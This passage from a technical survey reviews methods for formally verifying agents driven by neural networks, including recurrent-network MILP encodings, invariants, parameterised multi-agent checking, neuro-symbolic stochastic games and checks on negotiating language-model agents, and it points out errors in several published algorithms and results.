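hₜ = ReLU(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁),

where W and U are matrices of weights. The network then computes its action from hₜ. Such an agent can make up for a partial view of its environment. For example, if it sees a pendulum's angle but not its speed, it can estimate the speed from successive angles.

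Akintunde and colleagues (2019) converted the recurrent network into a feed-forward one, for which an encoding already existed. To compute the agent's t-th action, they stacked t copies of the recurrent layer and fed in all t observations at once. Each observation must be stored until the corresponding copy of the layer uses it, and they tried two ways of doing this. "Input on start" multiplies every observation by W at the beginning and carries the products forward. "Input on demand" carries the raw observations forward and multiplies each one by W only when it is used.

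Input on start and input on demand both give exactly the same actions as the recurrent network, but they differ greatly in size. In the pendulum experiment, an observation is two numbers, while its product with W is 16, one per hidden unit. For eight steps, input on start needed 11,130 variables and input on demand needed 4,970. Gurobi took at least 240 seconds to solve each of the larger programs and about 0.7 seconds to solve each of the smaller ones.

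The property was that the pendulum is no more than a given angle to the left of vertical after k steps. One counterexample shows a clear fault in the policy. The pendulum starts upright and motionless, the agent pushes it the same way three times in a row, and the pendulum ends up 0.046 radians to the left of vertical.

Unrolling repeats a lot of work because the program contains a separate stack for every action. Eight steps need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer, although running the agent applies that layer only eight times. Each stack also carries the observations it has not yet processed from layer to layer. Together, these make the published variable counts grow with the cube of the horizon.

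Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, avoid the repetition by making the hidden state a variable of the program. Constraints link hₜ to hₜ₋₁, just as they link each state of the environment to the previous one, so the program needs one copy of the network per step.

### Bounds first, then the exact program

In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues extended this encoding to several agents, each with its own observations and hidden state. They write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes a single path, and a system satisfies the formula if all its paths do.

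They explain their method with a small recurrent network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which lie between 0 and 1 and can change at every step. It computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = 0.

Is z at most 2 after two steps, and after three?

Bound propagation through time can give an answer with little computation. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic that covers the agent's memory as well as the environment. Here y₁ lies between 0 and 1, and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1. Therefore z is at most 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. This proves the claim for two steps. For three steps the answer is "unknown", because the bounds may be too wide.

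The recursive MILP gives the exact answer. It contains three linked copies of the network, and the solver maximizes z₃ and compares the result with 2. The maximum is 0. The bounds did not show this because they treated y₁ and y₂ as independent. But y₁ can be 1 only if x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, in which case y₂ is also 1. In general, y₁ − y₂ equals −2x₁ if x₂ ≥ x₁, and −x₁ − x₂ otherwise. This difference is never positive, so z stays at 0 forever.

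Adaptive splitting uses the quickly computed bounds to remove switches from the exact program. Here the input of y₂ is never negative, so y₂ needs no switch, and three steps take six switches instead of nine. The tool checks the bounds first and builds the program only if they are inconclusive.

The published bound test contains a mistake. To show that a weighted sum of state components stays below a limit, it evaluates the sum only with all components at their lower bounds and with all at their upper bounds. Suppose the claim is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5 and both components range from 0 to 1. Both evaluations give 0, so the test accepts the claim, although x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 violate it. A correct test uses the upper bound for components with positive weights and the lower bound for those with negative weights. The published test is correct for conditions on one component at a time, such as an angle.

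### A gap in the proof for bounded formulas

Hosseini and colleagues prove that checking bounded LTL formulas is decidable by breaking each formula into its parts. Their Lemma 3 states that if we can decide whether a system satisfies φ and whether it satisfies ψ, we can also decide "φ and ψ", "φ or ψ" and "not φ". This works for "and", since all paths satisfy "φ and ψ" exactly when all satisfy φ and all satisfy ψ, but it doesn't work for "or".

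Suppose a robot starts at position 0 and has to move one step left or right. It doesn't satisfy "right of 0 after one step", because it may go left, or "left of 0 after one step", because it may go right. But every path satisfies "left or right of 0 after one step". If the robot may also stay at 0, it satisfies none of the three formulas. So the answers for the parts of a formula don't determine the answer for the whole. Negation has the same problem, because a system can fail to satisfy both a formula and its negation.

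The theorem itself is still true, because we can encode the whole formula at once. A bounded formula depends only on the first k steps. We can therefore write a program whose variables describe one path of k steps and require that path to violate the entire formula, with a switch for each "or". (Strict inequalities can appear in the negated formula. The solver can handle them by maximizing the margin by which they hold.)

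The distinction matters in practice too, since "safe within two steps" is an "or" of this kind.

### Lassos and invariants

Without a deadline, no algorithm can settle every question. Hosseini and colleagues combine three methods that search up to a chosen depth and return "unknown" if they find nothing conclusive:

| Method | "Always φ" | "Eventually φ" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded check | can disprove | can prove |
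| Lasso search | no use | can disprove |
| Inductive invariant | can prove | can disprove |

The bounded check works as it did for bounded CTL.

A lasso is a path that returns to an earlier state without having reached φ. The system can repeat the loop forever, so "eventually φ" is false. If the walker on ice keeps sliding against the edge at the starting tile, its path is a lasso with a loop of one step. For agents with memory, both the environment state and the agents' hidden states have to repeat. An agent whose memory counts the steps therefore never produces a lasso, even if nothing else changes.

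The accompanying text defines a lasso correctly, but the published algorithm can report one where none exists. It computes the set of states reachable at each step without meeting φ, and reports a lasso if two of these sets overlap. Suppose x starts anywhere from 0 to 1 and grows by 1 at each step. The state 1 is reachable at step 0 and at step 1, so the algorithm reports that "eventually x ≥ 10" is false, but every path gets there within ten steps and none repeats a state. Adding an equality constraint to the program, so that a single path must have the same state at both times, would fix this.

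An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains all the starting states and that the system can't leave. If φ is true throughout the set, it is true forever. (An invariant on which φ is false everywhere likewise disproves "eventually φ".)

If the controller in the one-number system from the section on integer programs always picks minus, every state in the starting range of 0 to 0.9 moves to a state between 0 and 0.5. The starting range is therefore an invariant, and since all of it is below 1.8, the system stays safe forever.

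Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 method tries only one candidate, the safe region itself. It checks whether any step from a safe state could end outside the region, whatever the agent's memory contains. If the check passes, the result is reliable, but the check also fails for some systems that are safe. Suppose a pole leans as far as the specification allows and is falling outward. That state is safe, but the next one won't be, so the check fails even if the agent never lets the pole reach that state.

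The 2025 algorithm runs two searches for better candidates. One starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds the states reachable in one more step, until a step adds nothing new. The other starts with the whole state space and repeatedly replaces the current set with the states reachable from it in one step, until φ is true in every remaining state.

For instance, let x start between 1 and 2 and halve at each step, within a state space from 0 to 16. The forward search never finishes, because every step adds smaller numbers. But after three steps from any state in the space, x is at most 2. The algorithm combines this with a check of the first few steps from the actual start to prove "always x ≤ 2". For "always x > 0", both searches fail at every depth, although the claim is true. Lasso search can't disprove "eventually x ≤ 0" either, because x never returns to an earlier value. The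 tool can only return "unknown" for these last two properties.

### Experiments with recurrent agents

Hosseini and colleagues tested their tool on three tasks from Gymnasium and one from PettingZoo, two libraries of simulated environments for reinforcement learning. They used a 16-core workstation and limited each run to 10,000 seconds.

| Task | Agents | Recurrent layers | Property | Search limit |
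| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart pole | 1 | one of 16 or 32 units, or two of 16 | the pole always stays balanced | 9 steps |
| Pendulum | 1 | one of 10 or 20 units, or two of 10 | the pendulum eventually gets upright | 20 steps |
| Lunar lander | 1 | two of 32 units | the tilt is small at step k | 10 steps |
| Simple spread | 2 or 4 | two of 8 units | nested deadlines for reaching a landmark | two deadlines of up to 9 steps |

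As in the 2018 pendulum work, the model approximates the physics with piecewise linear functions. When a property must hold forever, even a tiny error per step could eventually add up to a large one. A modeler could guard against this by including the possible error in the environment's responses.

The lunar lander allows a direct comparison of the three methods for recurrent agents. With a tilt limit of π/30, the times in seconds were:

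| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Direct encoding (2023) | With bounds and splitting (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 195 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

Giving up unrolling helped most, making the five-step check about 110 times faster. Hosseini and colleagues report that adaptive splitting speeds up checks over longer horizons by around another order of magnitude, but their figures for ten steps show a factor of 3.5 to 4. The gain is much larger for one and two steps, where the bounds alone are enough to decide the result.

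For the pendulum, bound propagation alone gave no conclusive results. The runs for the 10-unit policy took between 32 and 183 seconds. With 20 units, they took at least 30 times as long, and with two layers of 10 units, three of the four runs timed out.

In the cart-pole task, the tool quickly found violations by the 16-unit policy. It reported that the two-layer policy keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, which it proved in 5 to 12 seconds for each of four angle limits. This would be a remarkable result, but there are reasons to be cautious about it:

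- As printed, the property limits the pole's angle on one side only, so a pole that falls the other way would satisfy it.
- For three of the limits, the proof supposedly came from the search that begins with the whole state space, and succeeded at depth 1. That space includes carts 4.8 units from the center, and the property requires the cart to be within 1 unit. No cart could get there in a single step. Either the tool used a smaller state space than the published one, or something went wrong.
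- For the 32-unit policy, the tool proved the tightest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds. A pole that never leans more than π/40 never leans more than π/30 or π/10 either, yet the tool timed out on both.

The results for simple spread can't be right as printed, because the paper reports that the stricter of two formulas holds and the weaker one fails. The stricter formula requires that within t steps, an agent reaches a landmark and stays there for t steps. The weaker one requires only that the agent is at a landmark at some point in each of several overlapping windows of t steps. An agent that stays for t steps is there during part of every window, so the stricter formula implies the weaker one. The labels are probably swapped. The running times, which grow almost exponentially with t, are still informative.

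### Any number of agents

The number of robots in a swarm may change over time. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) shows how to check a property for every possible number of agents at once.

The model is a neural interpreted system in which all the agents are copies of one template. An agent's next state can depend on its own action and on which actions occurred in the group, but not on which agents performed them or how many did. This restriction suits a colony that is safe as long as any member stands guard, but not a group of aircraft, where it matters which pilot climbed.

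The specifications are in bounded CTL, with an added "for all agents". For example, a formula can state that any two agents are both alive after k steps on some path. Each formula may use "some path" or "every path", but not both. Kouvaros and colleagues consider two problems:

- **Parameterised verification:** is the formula true for every number of agents (at least as many as the formula mentions)?
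- **Emergence identification:** is there a threshold such that the formula is true for every number of agents from there on, and if so, what is it?

Because the agents are interchangeable, a statement about any two agents only has to be checked for agents 1 and 2. A single "zero-one agent" represents all the others and records, for each local state, whether at least one of them is in it (one) or none are (zero). Agents in the same state may choose different actions, so the zero-one agent can perform any combination of the permitted actions. Merging the agents loses no relevant information, because only the set of actions matters.

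A larger group can do everything a smaller one can, since the extra agents can copy somebody else. The abstract system covers the behavior of every group with at least one agent beyond those in the formula, and for any fixed horizon, a large enough real group can reproduce everything the abstract system does. For a formula about m agents, this gives the following procedures:

- For "every path", check the abstract system and the real system with m agents. The formula is true for all group sizes exactly when it is true in both. If it is true in the abstract system, m + 1 is a threshold, and otherwise there is none.
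- For "some path", find the smallest real group that can reproduce the abstract system for the required number of steps. If the formula is true there, that group's size is a threshold, and otherwise there is none. To cover all group sizes, check the smaller groups too.

### The guarding game

Kouvaros and colleagues tried this on a game in which a colony needs a guard. Every agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. Guarding uses 2 points. Resting gains 1 point if somebody guards, but if nobody does, everyone loses 3. An agent with no points left dies. A small network with two hidden layers of four units takes an agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may guard or rest.

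The first property tested was whether any two agents can both be alive after k steps on some path. For k = 2, this is true with two agents. For k = 3, 4 and 5, it is false with two agents but true with three, so three is the threshold.

These answers are easy to check by hand. With two agents, the only way to survive two steps is to take turns, which leaves both with 2 points. Whoever guards next dies, and if nobody guards, both die. Three agents can keep going:

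| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Next guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Agent 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Agent 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Agent 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Agent 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Agent 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Agent 1 |

Step 5 is the same as step 2, so this path is a lasso. Three agents can therefore survive forever, as long as the network volunteers at 3 and 4 points. The published result covers only five steps.

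The second question was whether two or three given agents are alive after k steps on every path. This property already fails for k = 1 because the rule allows all the volunteers to rest, and training could not change that. The game is therefore a good demonstration of the reduction, but we learn little from it about the trained network.

The reduction is useful because checking time grows with the number of agents. Checking the first property for five steps took 61 seconds with two agents and 133 with three, and it timed out with six. But the zero-one agent also adds a lot of checking time. For the second property with three named agents, the abstract system took 2,197 seconds for five steps and timed out for three steps.

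### Which of these methods cover strategies

| Work | Number of agents | Networks | Time | Strategic operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akintunde and colleagues, 2019 | one | recurrent | bounded | no |
| Akintunde and colleagues, 2020 (bounded ATL) | fixed | feed-forward | bounded | yes |
| Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023 | one | recurrent | bounded, and "always" | no |
| Kouvaros and colleagues, 2024 | any | feed-forward | bounded | no |
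| Hosseini and colleagues, 2025 | fixed | recurrent | bounded and unlimited | no |

In the models with recurrent networks, every agent follows a fixed policy and only the environment has choices, so strategic operators would add little unless some agents were free to choose. Hosseini and colleagues mention ATL as a possible extension.

Their invariants can still support a strategic claim if someone supplies the strategy. In the one-number system, the controller that always picks minus keeps the system safe forever, so a controller free to choose the sign is *able* to do so. A failed search for an invariant doesn't show that the controller lacks this ability, since another strategy might work.

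The agents in the guarding game have choices, but formulas in the logic can't specify which agents make them. The environment has only one action, so "on some path" means that all the agents together can bring something about, not that one agent can do so alone. A single agent can survive the first step by guarding, which leaves it with 1 point. If the others then rest, it dies whether it guards or not. So no agent can guarantee its own survival for two steps, however large the colony is. Kouvaros and colleagues leave strategic properties to future work.

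*Parameterised Model Checking for Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) had already combined strategic operators with an arbitrary number of agents, for agents without neural networks. The problem is undecidable in general, but the paper gives a sound and complete procedure for a special class of systems. The procedure replaces the individual agents with counters, and the paper demonstrates it on a version of the train and controller example in which trains have priorities.

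## Other ways to check strategic ability when parts are learned

The MILP method covers a continuous range of starting states, but it doesn't model probabilities, assumes that coalitions observe the full state, and reached at most five steps ahead with two aircraft. Methods based on stochastic games, finite-state model checkers, language models and reachability tools each avoid at least one of these limits, but most either don't cover a continuous range of starting states or don't give exact answers.

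### Games with probabilities

Marta Kwiatkowska, David Parker and colleagues work with a model that closely resembles the neural interpreted system. In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022), two agents perceive a continuous environment through neural networks and choose their actions simultaneously. Unlike in the Imperial model, an agent's private state can change at random. The agents' goals are also defined by a reward instead of a formula. One agent tries to maximize the expected total reward, and the other tries to minimize it. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by β^k, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. The value of the game is the expected total that the maximizing agent can guarantee and that the other agent can prevent it from exceeding.

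The value can distinguish cases that bounded ATL treats alike. In the example of the two pilots who must choose different directions, neither can enforce or prevent safety. If safety is worth 1 and danger 0, a pilot who tosses a fair coin gets ½ on average whatever the other pilot does, and the other can hold the average to ½ in the same way, so the value is ½. If each pilot had ten directions and only one matching pair were dangerous, bounded ATL might give a different verdict, but it could not give a probability.

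The computation uses the fact that a perception network has only finitely many percepts. The network therefore divides the continuous space into finitely many regions, each with a single percept. For a ReLU network, these regions have flat sides. The algorithm starts with a value of 0 everywhere and repeats two steps:

1. Split the regions until, for each joint action, all states in a region move into the same regions.
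2. Pick one state in each region and solve a one-step game there. The payoff is the immediate reward plus β times the value of the region where the step ends.

One state per region is enough because the method requires rewards to be constant on each region. The algorithm stops when the values change by less than a chosen ε. Yan and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee an error below ε. But each repetition multiplies the error by at most β, so the remaining error is at most β/(1 − β) times the largest change in the last repetition, or 1.5 times that change for β = 0.6.

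The test of the algorithm used two cars in a four-by-four square, where one car tries to park and the other tries to crash into it. The run took 46 repetitions and 3,825 seconds, and ended with 4,096 regions (64 × 64) for each of the two parking spots the first car might be heading for. However, the perception function was a regular grid, not a neural network.

Discounting is a problem for safety. From some positions the car can't avoid a crash, and the computed strategy drives it away from its parking spot because a later crash has a smaller penalty. With β = 0.6, a crash penalty of 1,000 shrinks to about 6 if the crash happens ten steps later. The horizon is formally unlimited, but anything more than a few steps away hardly affects the value. The strategies may also depend on the full state, as in bounded ATL.

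### Two pilots who both want to be safe

Two pilots both want to avoid a collision, so a game in which one side wins what the other loses describes them poorly. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) give each agent its own reward and look for equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a correlated equilibrium, agents receive recommended actions through a shared signal, and none can gain by disobeying. The researchers require the equilibrium to hold after every possible course of events, and prefer equilibria with a high total reward.

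An algorithm that works backward from the end of the game and picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff at every point can end up with a very low total. In one example, a late position has two equilibria, one with payoffs of 0 and 8 for the two agents and another with payoffs of 5 and 2. The algorithm picks 0 and 8, so the agent who would get 0 steers the game to a different outcome, where it gets 1 and the other agent takes an arbitrarily large loss. If the algorithm had picked 5 and 2, both agents would have been willing to go there, for a total of 7. Yan and colleagues therefore start from any equilibrium and improve it one path at a time, holding the choices off that path fixed. The total never falls, though it may not reach the maximum.

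They applied this to the two-aircraft system with the same size of network as in the Imperial experiments. They added a trust level for each pilot, which changes at random depending on whether the pilot follows the advisory. All computations begin from a single starting state, so the program can simply run the networks at each point of the game tree. The optimization problem then contains no ReLUs, and the method works for any kind of network. The tree still grows quickly:

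| Steps | States without randomness | Time to build (s) | States with randomness for both pilots | Time to build (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 0.06 | 251 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 836 | 0.6 | 3,174 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 6,997 | 36.6 | 36,639 | 1,497 |

Computing the initial equilibria by backward induction took at most another 27 seconds.

This is about as far ahead as the MILP method got, but from one starting state instead of a four-foot range of them. Bounded ATL wouldn't need a MILP for a single starting state either. A program could run the networks on all 1,364 later states of the five-step tree and evaluate the formula from the leaves upward. The MILP is worth using only because it covers infinitely many starting states.

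The equilibrium strategies brought the aircraft to a safe separation in fewer steps than the zero-sum strategies did, as expected, because in the zero-sum game one pilot works against the other. The result is closer to ⟨⟨own, int⟩⟩X^k safe than to ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe, and it offers no protection against an intruder with different aims. Several equilibria can also exist, and two real pilots might not settle on the same one.

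### What an agent can do with what it sees

Both of these papers assume that agents see the full state. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, drop this assumption for one of two agents. That agent knows only its private state, its percepts and its own past actions, so its strategies are uniform, with perfect recall. The opponent sees everything, which is a cautious assumption for safety. (The same group treats the case without an opponent in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023).)

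The agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states that fit its observations. The algorithm maintains a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief. It repeatedly explores forward to beliefs where the bounds are still far apart and tightens them there. Yan and colleagues prove that the gap at the initial belief eventually falls below any chosen ε, and the bounds are valid whenever the user stops the algorithm.

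In the pursuit game example, a pursuer tries to catch an evader in a three-by-three square. The pursuer uses a network with 14 hidden neurons to identify which of nine cells it occupies, and it doesn't observe the evader's position. A capture is worth 100, and the discount factor β is 0.7. After 15 minutes, the computed bounds on the game's value were 5.07 and 9.18, and after two hours they were 5.28 and 6.63. A single certain capture eight steps from the start would have about the same value.

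A second, badly trained network often reports the wrong cell. The pursuer then chooses moves that don't suit its real position and never visits some parts of the square, so the evader hides there. Here a worse perception network makes the agent less able, an effect that ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X^k safe fails to capture because a fully informed pilot doesn't need the network.

Their other example is a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing and uses a network to predict whether the pedestrian will cross. The published bounds, 620.54 and 666.67, fit a reward of 200 for every step without a crash. The upper bound is the score for never crashing, and the lower bound is 46 less. A crash that was certain to happen five steps from the start and lasted one step would lower the score by only 200 × 0.7⁵ = 33.6, so these bounds neither prove nor rule out that the car can always avoid the pedestrian. In simulations,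 the computed strategies were often safe, but not when the network detected the pedestrian's intention late.

Every run began from a belief with only one or two possible states, and only one of the runs converged within two hours. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, reduce the work of using the bounds. Each agent solves one linear program per move during the game instead of storing a complete strategy. The result is within ε of the game's value at the initial belief. But the bounds still come from the slow computation beforehand, and in the pursuit game they were about 1 apart (5.07 and 6.07) after two hours.

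### Turning the network into a finite model

A model checker for finite systems can handle far richer formulas. ATL*AS, a tool by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, accepts all of ATL*. This includes properties that no bounded formula can express, such as ⟨⟨own⟩⟩GF safe, which means that the ownship can ensure that the aircraft are safe infinitely often.

The tool converts the temporal part of a formula into an automaton, which reads a run of the system and tracks whether the run satisfies that part. It combines the automaton with the system and solves the resulting game between the coalition and the other agents. For finite runs, it starts with all non-failure states and repeatedly removes those from which the coalition can't guarantee staying in the set. For infinite runs, the winner depends on which states recur forever. Strategies may use the entire history and the full state,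 and there are no probabilities. The worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Under the published definition for formulas about finite runs, a coalition can ensure a property if it has a strategy for which every run that ends satisfies that property. A coalition that can prevent any run from ending can therefore "ensure" anything. A step counter that forces every run to end would avoid this.

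To use such a tool on a neural system, someone must first replace the continuous states with finitely many cells. The one-number system from the section on integer programs needs only three:

- A: x from 0 to 0.5
- B: x above 0.5 and up to 0.9
- C: everything else, treated as unsafe.

From A, both signs lead back to A. From B, minus leads to A, while plus leads to B or C, depending on the exact value of x. A finite-state checker can therefore show that ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G safe is true without being given a strategy, whereas the invariants of Hosseini and colleagues require one.

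When the cell doesn't determine the successor, as with plus from B, the modeler has to decide whether the opponents or the coalition chooses it. If the opponents choose, a verdict that the coalition can achieve something also holds for the real system. If the coalition chooses, a verdict that it can't achieve something also holds. If the wrong side is given the choice, the verdict may not hold for the real system. The same applies to a cell in which the network outputs different advisories for different states.

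For larger systems, the main obstacle is the number of cells. Suppose we divide the two-aircraft system into cells of 10 feet for the altitude gap, 50 ft/min for each climb rate and one second for τ. If the gap ranges from −3,000 to 3,000 feet, each climb rate from −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, and τ from 0 to 40 seconds, there are 246 million cells. With nine possible advisories for each pilot, there are about 20 billion states. ATL*AS uses a compressed representation that can sometimes handle very large sets, and Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli found it much faster than listing states one by one. It is unclear whether it would compress the irregular boundaries of a trained network.

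### Guessing a strategy and checking it

Finding a strategy is usually harder than checking one. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) use a language model to find strategies and a model checker to check them. They work in NatATL, a variant of ATL in which a strategy is a short list of rules and an agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. For example, a pilot's strategy might be to accelerate at g/3 if the advisory is CL1500 and otherwise keep the current climb rate. A formula states that a coalition has a strategy whose conditions have a total length of at most k.

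Existing tools go through every possible list. With p basic statements and logical connectives and m actions, the number of lists grows in the worst case like p^(k²) · m^k. For p = 6 and m = 3, that is about 270 million lists for k = 3 and 230 trillion for k = 4. Once a strategy is fixed, however, the checker only has to delete the actions the strategy doesn't use and test whether all remaining paths satisfy the goal.

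Aruta and colleagues used the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and built a set of 4,211 test problems. Their pipeline gave the right outcome in 92% of cases. It handled systems with up to 50 states, coalitions of 11 agents and bounds up to k = 100, far beyond what exhaustive search could manage.

The pipeline accepts a strategy only if the checker confirms it, so a "yes" is as reliable as the checker, however bad the language model is. A "no" is much less reliable, because the language model may just have failed to generate the right strategy.

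These systems are finite and contain no neural networks, but the same approach would suit a neural interpreted system. A language model could propose a rule that uses only what the pilot can observe, and VENMAS could check that all paths are safe when the pilot follows that rule.

Language models can also translate a plain-language requirement into a formula, but no checker catches mistakes in the translation. If the requirement is that the ownship can stay safe for three seconds, a language model might write ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X³ safe instead of the nested formula. Proving this wouldn't establish the requirement, because the formula only requires safety at the third second. One safeguard is to try the formula on tiny systems where the correct answer is obvious.

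### Overestimating where the system can go

A reachability tool starts with a set of states, computes a set containing every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats this from the new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over those steps. The cell method of Julian and Kochenderfer works this way, as does JuliaReach. Such a tool needs to keep only the current set, whereas a MILP for k steps contains at least k copies of the network. This makes longer horizons easier to check in principle, but the overestimate can grow until the set includes unsafe states the system can't reach.

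These tools check whether a given controller is safe, not strategic ability. If a pilot may choose between two accelerations, the tool can include the results of both in the next set. But the set doesn't record who chose what, so the tool can't show that one pilot has a good response to everything the other might do. It can still confirm a strategy already written into the controller.

Cameras also make verification difficult, because no one has an exact formula for the image that a state produces. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) replaces the perception network with a statistical bound on its error, obtained by conformal prediction. In the basic form of this technique, one might measure the error in 99 test situations and use the fifth largest as the bound. In a new situation drawn from the same source, the error will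 be within that bound with at least 95% probability. Errors often depend on the state, so the paper divides the states into regions with separate bounds, and chooses the regions so that the errors inflate the reachable set as little as possible.

The guarantee is then statistical. If each of ten steps has its own 95% bound, simply adding up the chances of failure leaves a guarantee of only 50% for all ten. A worse problem in strategic settings is that an opponent can choose the situation. The evader in the pursuit game did well by exploiting the places where the pursuer's network was wrong, and an error bound for typical situations doesn't cover such an opponent.

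### Agents that are language models

Applying the MILP method to a language-model agent would require three things that are usually missing:

- **An environment model.** The agent may deal with websites, other companies' software and people, none of which come with piecewise linear update rules.
- **A finite and fairly small set of actions.** Free text allows an astronomical number of messages.
- **A network the solver can handle.** Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion weights, 2.5 million times as many as one of the two-aircraft networks. Language models also multiply internal values by each other, so they aren't piecewise linear.

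The last requirement no longer applies if the modeler allows the agent to take any available action at each step. Suppose an agent can only send offers, acceptances and rejections to a payment system with known rules. A finite-state checker could then establish that no sequence of messages leads to a payment above a limit. This result would hold for any language model, including an adversarial one, but it would not show whether a particular model negotiates well.

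Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, instead check messages while the agents are running. They start from Agent2Agent, a standard introduced by Google that lets agents with different owners delegate tasks and negotiate. The standard specifies how messages travel but does not require negotiations to be fair or efficient. Albayaydh and Zhao write the rules of a negotiation as constraints on messages. A program then checks each message, and repairs it if necessary, before the other agent receives it.

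The paper reports 30 trials per condition with each of two language models. Without a fixed protocol, about 97% of negotiations succeeded for one model (one failure) and 93.3% for the other (two failures). With a protocol, all of them succeeded, but with so few failures to begin with, the improvement could easily be chance. The run-time checks also reduced the variation in outcomes for both models. In a third task, which involved dividing goods among three parties, only 4.2% of trials succeeded, and the paper reports this as a failure.

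The auction experiment is more informative about strategies. In this type of auction, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is the best strategy whatever the others bid. One model did so in every trial, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were close to that value. Both models had an optimal strategy available, but the rules didn't make them use it.

A run-time check can block a message that breaks a rule, but it can't establish what an agent could bring about through a series of permitted messages, which is the question ATL was designed to answer. Albayaydh and Zhao write that, to their knowledge, nobody had used formal verification of multi-agent systems to check that language-model agents follow negotiation protocols. Aruta and colleagues combine a language model with a strategic model checker, but this doesn't contradict that claim, because their language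 model writes strategies for other agents and isn't itself the agent being checked.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it checks | Information | Chance | Horizon | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MILP | Bounded ATL | Full | No | Fixed; up to 5 steps for two aircraft | Exact for a continuous range of starting states, apart from rounding |
| Zero-sum stochastic games | Expected discounted reward | Full | Yes | Unlimited, but later steps count less | Approximates the value, with an error that shrinks at each repetition |
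| Equilibria | Expected reward of each agent | Full | Yes | Fixed; up to 4 steps for two aircraft | An equilibrium from one starting state, perhaps not the best |
| One-sided stochastic games | Expected discounted reward | One agent has only its percepts and memory | Yes | Unlimited, but later steps count less | Valid upper and lower bounds, which may be far apart |
| ATL*AS | ATL* | Full, with memory | No | Finite or infinite runs | Exact for the finite model; depends on the abstraction for the real system |
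| Proposed strategies | NatATL | Depends on the conditions allowed in the rules | No | Unlimited | "Yes" is proved; "no" may be wrong |
| Overestimated reachable sets | Safety on all paths | Set by the controller | Only in statistical versions | Fixed; limited by growing overestimates | "Safe" is correct, or correct with a stated probability; alarms may be false |
| Run-time message checks | Rules for messages | The messages sent | No | One message at a time | Catches messages that break a rule; proves nothing about ability |
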